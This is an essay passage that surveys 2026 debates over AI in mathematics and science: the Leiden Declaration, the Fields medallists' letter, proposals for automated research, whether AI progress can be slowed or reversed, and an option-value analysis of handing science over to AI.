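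People could keep authority over the goals of research with little time and effort. A city makes only a few decisions a year as important as whether to study asthma, while the AI may take millions of steps to carry one out. Heidari and Mohseni leave this authority with people even on their urgent-need track, where AI does the investigation and interpretation alone. Requiring people to understand the science takes much more time and effort because the requirement applies to every claim, so it needs a better justification in a field where delay does harm.

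### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians had begun to write their own rules for AI before the largest AI results arrived. About 60 researchers from ten countries met in Leiden in September 2025 to discuss machines in mathematics, and a smaller group then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The group published it on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. One of the drafters, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, said he could not remember so much debate over such a short text (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*).

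The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to disclose when they use AI, to take sole responsibility for the correctness of what they publish, and to give credit only to people. It does not ask anyone to stop using AI. It says results should still appear in peer-reviewed journals, with press releases and blog posts in a supporting role. It also asks governments to pay for public computing and regulate the AI industry, and it tells mathematicians that protecting their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results".

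One of those values is autonomy. Mathematicians have long chosen their own problems, and the Leiden declaration warns that they may start to choose whatever AI is good at. Karthik Ganapathy, who helped write it, told UC San Diego that the direction of research often comes from years of deep thought by communities of mathematicians across generations. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, agrees with the values but thinks the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to serve those values. The demand for peer review may be an example. Journals are one way to find out whether a proof is correct and worth reading, but a Lean certificate now checks correctness faster and more reliably.

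The second declaration came on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Tao (2026) published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on behalf of 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They argue that solving problems is only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding, and that AI companies have turned it into a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to lead to talks, simpler proofs and eventually a textbook, so a solution was a sign that people had learned something. If solutions arrive in a rush, with no careful account of the new ideas, they no longer show that mathematicians have learned anything. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

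The medallists call for urgent attention to all this but propose no specific rules. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, explains his disappointment in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics. But universities have spent decades judging mathematicians by how many papers they publish, and he finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it. He thinks the medallists missed their chance to change that system.

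*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that departments hire people based on talks, discussion, mentoring and oral examinations, and stop treating papers alone as proof of ability. An aligned AI could write a good paper for anyone, but it could not answer questions at a blackboard in their place.

Timothy Gowers refused to sign for a different reason. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees with the medallists that people learn from problems they can't solve. When he was about eleven, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which helped him when his teachers reached the subject years later. However, he thinks that some mathematicians want understanding mainly in order to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly in order to understand, and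 he doesn't want to tell either kind that their temperament is wrong. His objection also applies to anyone who wants "the mathematical community" to decide what matters, because an AI that asked its members would get conflicting answers.

### The case for more automation

Some scientists want AI to do much more of the work. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, argue for teams of AI agents in which one proposes ideas, another criticises them, a third tests them against data and a fourth coordinates the rest. Several of them built such a system, Denario, and report that it found, on its own, the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect. They believe that AI could search vast numbers of possible theories that people would never have time to consider.

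Jimenez and colleagues stop short of arguing for full automation. They think AI excels at extending and combining existing ideas, while people frame new questions, recognise which results matter and take responsibility for where science goes. They also want every AI-assisted paper to come with a record that lets others rerun the work, and they would require an AI to get a person's recorded permission before starting a physical experiment or doing anything irreversible.

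Their division of labour is fragile because much of it depends on what AI cannot do. An AI that was better than people at every part of research would also be better at framing new questions. That would leave people with responsibility, which Heidari and Mohseni and Braverman defend without assuming that people are better at anything.

Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer also defend a role for human scientists without assuming that people are better at science. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), they imagine that aliens land on Earth already knowing everything scientists hope to find out. Scientists would be busier than ever, because it might take generations to learn what the aliens knew and debate how it differed from human ideas. Kempes and Krakauer think scientists look unnecessary only if science is viewed narrowly, as a supply of useful solutions. A Bugatti can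 cover a marathon's distance in about 12 minutes, ten times faster than the world record holder, but nobody thinks this makes the runner pointless. Quartz watches nearly destroyed the Swiss watch industry in the 1970s, but it recovered by making mechanical watches that people admire for the skill involved.

The alien example is the best of these because it gives scientists something worth doing without competing. In that example, people no longer make the discoveries, so it supports studying an AI's results more than competing with the AI. The watch example is less reassuring because the Swiss industry survived by selling luxuries, and if science survived the same way, it would be a pursuit for people who could afford it.

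### Where the proposals conflict

| | Who decides what to study | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Heidari and Mohseni | The people affected set priorities, and researchers choose hypotheses and methods | Any task, if the community can still explain and contest the result |
| *Leiden Declaration* | Mathematicians | Any task, if authors disclose it and answer for the result |
| Fields medallists | They propose no rule | They propose no rule |
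| Jimenez and colleagues | Human scientists | Most of the research, with a person's permission for risky steps |

The Leiden text calls for mathematicians to choose their own problems, while Kitcher thinks everyone affected should have a say. If an AI asked the public what to work on and most people chose fusion power, it would have to ignore the mathematicians to satisfy Kitcher. Heidari and Mohseni would let the public set priorities and researchers choose methods, but they admit that the boundary is not sharp. The conflict is mild in pure mathematics, since few outsiders care which conjecture comes next. It is much more serious in medicine, where patients may be dying of a disease that researchers find less interesting than another.

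They also disagree about when to release results. OpenAI released its October papers without the prior peer review that the Leiden authors would have wanted. Heidari and Mohseni approve of open releases with proofs that a computer can check, but not of results that arrive faster than people can examine them. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, is more relaxed in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working, and he welcomes additions to public knowledge whoever makes them. He seems right to welcome the results, since people can study a published proof as slowly as they like. The medallists' complaint is stronger against results without a readable explanation, but an aligned AI could provide one.

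The rules about responsibility are harder to reconcile with the newest results. Under the Leiden rules, only human authors answer for a proof, but nobody can personally vouch for 17.4 million lines of code. Jimenez and colleagues would keep people responsible and find new ways to record each AI agent's contribution. Heidari and Mohseni go further, saying that if AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, it would be hard to deny them the same standing. An aligned AI that explained its reasoning and corrected its mistakes might come closer to that standard than a co-author who had only skimmed the paper.

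In an ordinary laboratory, the proposals conflict most over what should happen when nobody objects. Heidari and Mohseni would, by default, require the asthma researchers to understand a method before adopting it. Jimenez and colleagues would let the AI proceed with the analysis, provided that it kept a full record and asked permission before any physical experiment. If the AI is aligned and children are struggling to breathe, the second rule is better, because the researchers can study the method afterwards and the city still decides what to do about the damp flats.

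## Whether rapid AI progress can be reversed

All of these proposals assume that people still have a choice. Some writers disagree because they expect AI to take over research whatever mathematicians, cities or governments want. An essay on the Cosmos Institute blog quotes the claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" regardless of what people choose now. If that is true, nobody can reserve any part of science for humans, and the argument against full automation fails at its last premise.

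People often shorten this view to a slogan, that there is no going back. The slogan runs together four claims:

1. Nobody can make a published result unknown again.
2. Nobody can take a capability away once many people have it.
3. Nobody can slow the pace of AI development.
4. People who lose a skill can never regain it.

The claim that AI progress can't be reversed and the claim that it can't be slowed each need their own evidence. Nobody could unpublish a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, but a company could still train its next model a year later than planned.

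### Published results

The claim about published results is true. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie holds that people cannot lose knowledge they have written down and copied widely, short of a social catastrophe. His example is the atomic bomb. In 1945 the American government published a history of the bomb project, and within a year a high-school physics teacher had reportedly used it to calculate the size of a bomb. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The suit eventually failed, and it drew a great deal of attention to the article.

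A published proof doesn't take away anyone's understanding. Dana Moshkovitz and her colleagues could study the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture only because OpenAI had released it. But publication permanently ends everyone else's chance to prove the result first.

A company can still choose to withhold an AI's results before they are published. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* disclosed on 21 September that a model the company had started training on 28 August had already settled more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI could have kept those proofs to itself, but probably not for long, since another company's model might have found them too.

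### Capabilities that many people have

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that even nuclear weapons, the usual example of a capability that nobody can take back, could be partly uninvented. In their account, bomb designers rely on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down. If designers stopped work for about two generations and trained no successors, this knowledge would die with them. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would have the textbooks but would partly have to invent it again.

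*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* bases its argument on the history of the bomb and on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the American bomb, with measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The British took longer than the Americans too, although some of their scientists had worked on the American bomb.

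Missing skills do not explain all of the Soviet delay, because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was also a huge task. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that later builders would know how hard the task was, could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and might manage with a cruder design. Their prediction remains untested because nuclear weapons design has never stopped for two generations. Still, they make it plausible that people could dismantle a nuclear capability so that rebuilding it would take years.

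This argument fits AI badly. Someone who steals a bomb doesn't learn how to make another, but a trained AI model is a file, and anyone who copies it and has enough computers to run it can use all its capabilities without any apprenticeship. Building the next model may well require tacit knowledge, and making the chips certainly does, so a long halt could make it harder to start again, but it would not remove the models people already had.

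Whether anyone can withdraw an AI capability depends mainly on who holds copies of the model. Companies run many of the most powerful models on computers they control, and can switch them off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which people were already using, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The government could not have done the same with a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

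People can also stop using a technology they still know how to make. Chemists still know how to make the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, but countries have almost entirely stopped producing them since signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It helped that manufacturers could switch to other gases. A hospital that gave up an AI better than people at every part of research would have nothing as good to switch to.

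### The pace of development

In 2022 Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, published an essay about slowing down AI. Her main complaint, as Matuschak summarises it in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is that people in the field treat slowing down as impossible or even unthinkable without having thought about it much. She also noticed that these people are ambitious enough to try to build something like a god, but give up on slowing the work down at the first difficulty.

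Her organisation, AI Impacts, looks for precedents. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. One case is geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its value at between 1 and 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Another case, covered in the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

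These cases are good evidence that people don't always build whatever benefits them, but weaker evidence that they will hold back from using AI in science. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone, so no country has much reason to go first, whereas a chemist who uses AI keeps most of the benefit. Holding back can also be a mistake, since challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines to the public sooner.

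In a closer precedent from biology, leading researchers asked their colleagues in 1974 to pause certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. They agreed on safety rules at a conference in California the next year, and the experiments resumed. The pause slowed a promising technology without ending it, and it involved a small number of laboratories whose members largely knew one another.

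Several people and institutions tried to slow AI in 2026, with mixed results.

| Event in 2026 | Effect by early December | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic, 12 June | Two models unavailable until 1 July | Reversal, for 19 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A later model came out in November | Slowing of one release |
| Bill to ban superintelligence, September | None, since it is not law | Neither |
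| Anthropic delays its next model, 30 November | Pretraining put back at least six weeks | Slowing |
| OpenAI proposes agreed limits, 30 November | None, since nobody has agreed to any | Neither |

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief said had fallen short in alignment tests. So a company can hold back a finished product it was about to sell.

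Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Dario Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), saying the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Nobody can check this figure, which comes from a model, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' large ones would continue.

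An agreement among the companies could achieve more. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

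Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (*Reason*, November 2026) argues that some existing AI has these traits. If so, passing the bill would reverse some progress as well as slow further progress.

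People can slow AI progress, though nobody has yet slowed it by much. Slowing it further would not be enough to preserve human understanding, because slower progress would not lead anyone to study biology.

### Skills that people have lost

People can regain a lost skill. Some archaeologists believe they have done so with making Stone Age flint tools, which had died out in industrial societies. But MacKenzie points out that nobody can tell how closely their methods match those of the original toolmakers, and that recovering a skill isn't necessarily easier than acquiring it the first time. If biologists stopped doing experiments for two generations, their old papers might help their successors about as much as Fuchs's sketch helped the Soviet designers.

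An aligned AI would change this, because the successors would also have a teacher. It could watch a student's hands, explain what had gone wrong and set another exercise. Relearning mathematics would be even easier, since students could use a proof checker to see at once whether an argument worked. People can recover a lost skill much more easily if an AI still has it.

Recovering a whole science takes more than an AI tutor. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) argues that to make disarmament hard to undo, countries would have to take apart an entire system, including its materials, skills and institutions and what the weapons mean to people. Human science is a similar system. If universities closed their biology departments and children no longer thought of research as something a person might do, even an excellent AI tutor would have very few students. Somebody would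 first have to want the old system back and pay to restore it.

Keeping a skill alive is much easier than reviving it. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced bomb designers, and the number was falling fast. A few dozen people can preserve a difficult craft if they train others before they retire.

### The dispute over the October release

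Mathematicians argued about several of these claims at once when OpenAI released its solutions to 372 open problems. Before the release, OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an advisory board. They instead formed an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says the members signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements.

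AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, but it also asks companies that already have significant results to release them responsibly and as soon as possible. If nobody understands a proof, it says, the company should have its model rewrite it as a normal paper, with credit for earlier ideas. The company should also publish the prompts, the estimated cost, and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. It should help pay for the work of understanding the proof, but let mathematicians direct that work.

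OpenAI took some of this advice. It published many formal proofs and the number of problems it had attempted, and promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the results. It put the papers in its own repository, although the group had wanted one that no AI company controlled. It did not agree to stop testing its internal models on mathematics, arguing that it needed these tests to develop better tools for scientists.

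The next day the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (AHM, 2026). It accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central premise, called the release of over 700 files a demonstration of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

OpenAI had ignored the group's opening request, as the association said, but that request was about testing. Once OpenAI had the proofs, the group wanted it to publish them, and keeping them secret would have left mathematicians working for years on problems that OpenAI had already solved.

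The association had existed for less than a month. Its founders announced it in AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) as a way to protect mathematics from AI companies. AHM's *Members* sets out two commitments that everyone who joins must make:

- not to give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity;
- not to publish mathematical texts that an AI model wrote.

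Members can also join an "AI-free caucus" and promise not to use AI models in their research. Shortly after the release, the association had 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008, with 654 in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). Far more people had signed the Fields medallists' letter, but signing it didn't require them to give up a useful tool.

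After Anthropic's mathematician announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the association widened its complaint. AHM (2026) argued that companies now control programs that are instruments of scientific power and called for democratic oversight of those companies.

Scott Aaronson thought the association's attack on the October release was misguided. He called it "totally untenable" to hold that nobody should use AI to solve mathematicians' open problems and spoil their fun. He wrote that this position serves some mathematicians' career interests, without any argument that refraining would benefit the public. He also argued that it goes against the principle that anyone, even a hated corporation, may try to solve a mathematical problem. And he thought nobody could enforce it, because anyone with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription will soon have the same capabilities.

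Aaronson is unfair to the association in one respect, because its members do appeal to the public interest when they warn about corporate power and about students who never learn to think for themselves. But these are reasons to regulate companies and teach students properly. They don't show that the public would be better off without a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson's objection also has little force against the caucus, because its members give up AI in their own research and leave everyone else free to use it.

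Aaronson's point about enforcement is right in the long run. But in September, very few companies had models that could do this, and the advisory group was addressing those companies. If they had agreed, mathematicians might have had some months to prepare. He also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to pace their progress, so he doesn't think all restraint is hopeless.

The caucus can keep several hundred people in practice at doing mathematics without AI, and they could teach others if mathematicians ever wanted to work that way again. It cannot erase known results or take a capability away from anyone.

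### When everyone prefers restraint and nobody practises it

As an invented example, suppose a field has 100 mathematicians, all of whom would prefer that humans keep doing its research. Anyone who uses AI gains 3 units, from writing papers faster and having a better chance of a job. But everyone in the field loses 0.1 units for each person who uses AI, because fewer people attend seminars and fewer students learn the craft.

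If nobody uses AI, everyone is at 0. If one person starts, she gains 3 and loses 0.1, so she is 2.9 better off. The same is true for every other member, however many colleagues have already started. So all 100 use AI, and each ends up with 3 − (100 × 0.1) = −7. Everyone is then worse off than if they had all refrained, even though nobody has made a mistake.

This is a collective action problem, and pledges only partly solve it. If 65 members abstain and 35 don't, each abstainer is at −3.5 and each user at −0.5. The abstainers have made everyone better off than at −7, but they gain only 3.5 each, while each user gains 6.5. Some people will abstain anyway because they enjoy working without AI, so their private gain from using it is less than 3 units. AHM accepts that individual action is not enough and also calls for large-scale coordination. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard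 CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026) describes a two-day meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October, which included a working group on coordinated action.

Members could coordinate by signing a pledge that takes effect only when 90 of the 100 have signed, so that nobody gives up AI alone. Each of the 90 would then be at −1, which is better than −7. Departments could also reduce the private gain by hiring people on the basis of their talks and oral examinations, as Etingof and Gerovitch propose.

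All of this leaves out people outside the field. When all 100 members use AI, the field loses 700 units in total. If patients and engineers gain more than 700 from the results, an agreement not to use AI resembles a cartel that protects its members by harming the public. This is the best version of Aaronson's complaint. The agreement might be justified in much of pure mathematics, where outsiders may gain very little, but it would be indefensible in cancer research.

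An aligned AI that understood the problem could help the members reach an agreement, for instance by counting signatures and truthfully telling each person how many others had signed. It could not force outsiders to join. It also should not treat all 100 people's requests for its help as proof that they were happy with the result.

### Whether people should accept what they cannot reverse

If nobody can undo something, it makes sense to accept it, meaning to admit that it has happened. Once someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician who plans her career as though it were still unproved is fooling herself. But accepting something can also mean approving of it, or letting the next thing of the same kind happen. We can't bring back the dodo, but that is no reason to let another bird die out.

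The October release shows the same gap. People can't make those 372 results unknown again, but they can still decide whether to train new mathematicians and whether to hand biology over to AI.

Some people argue instead that full automation is inevitable. The passage quoted in the Cosmos Institute essay concludes that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it. If full automation were inevitable, resisting it forever would be pointless, but its timing would still matter. Twenty extra years would let another generation do research that it values, and would make many patients wait longer for a cure. The evidence for inevitability is also poor. Companies and governments did slow some things in 2026, though only slightly. Belief in inevitability can also be self-fulfilling, because people who are sure that slowing down is impossible will not try.

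The argument against fully automating science doesn't depend on slowing AI. People could keep studying, practising and directing some of science even if AI advanced as fast as ever and everyone had access to it.

### When irreversibility is a reason to wait

Far from favouring acceptance, irreversibility can be a reason for caution. Suppose that people are deciding whether to hand a science over to an aligned AI, and that they could never take it back. There is a 60% chance that this turns out well and is worth 100. There is a 40% chance that people lose an understanding they turn out to value deeply, which is worth −80. Keeping the science in human hands is worth 0. The expected value of handing it over now is

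0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−80) = 28.

This is better than never handing it over. But suppose that people could wait until they knew which case they were in. They would hand it over in the good case and refuse in the bad one, which is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60,

less whatever the delay costs. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay costs less than 32. Economists call this advantage option value. It equals the 40% chance of an 80-unit loss that people avoid by keeping the choice open.

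The example assumes that waiting reveals whether students still want to understand a science that nobody needs them to practise. But people might learn only a little about this. The table shows how much waiting is worth when the evidence is sometimes wrong.

| How often the sign is right | Value of waiting, before the cost of delay | Highest delay cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 60 | 32 |
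| 80% of the time | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| 60% of the time | 28 | 0 |

A sign that is right 60% of the time doesn't help here, because handing the science over would be the best choice whatever the sign indicated. So caution makes sense only if people use the time to learn something. They might learn most by letting AI take over one field and watching what happens to its students, which is close to what is now happening in mathematics.

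Defenders of speed can reasonably reply that deaths during a delay are irreversible too, even though a society that waits can still change its mind. The calculation can include these deaths as a harm of delay, and the results then differ greatly between fields. If each unit stands for 10,000 lives, people should accept at most 320,000 deaths in exchange for perfect information. A disease that kills 50,000 people a month reaches that figure in less than six and a half months, while a ten-year delay in astrophysics might cause no deaths.

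People may also be able to keep the option without waiting. If the AI is aligned, it will give the work back when people ask for it, so handing over a science is irreversible only if no one is left who can take it up again. Suppose that keeping enough scientists in training costs 5 units, and that if things go badly, people lose 10 units before they take the work back. Handing over now is then worth

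0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−10) − 5 = 51.

If a delay would reduce the value of waiting by 20, as it might in medicine, waiting is worth only 40, and it is better to hand the research to AI now and keep training scientists. In astrophysics, a delay might reduce that value by only 2, so waiting would be worth 58 and people could take their time.
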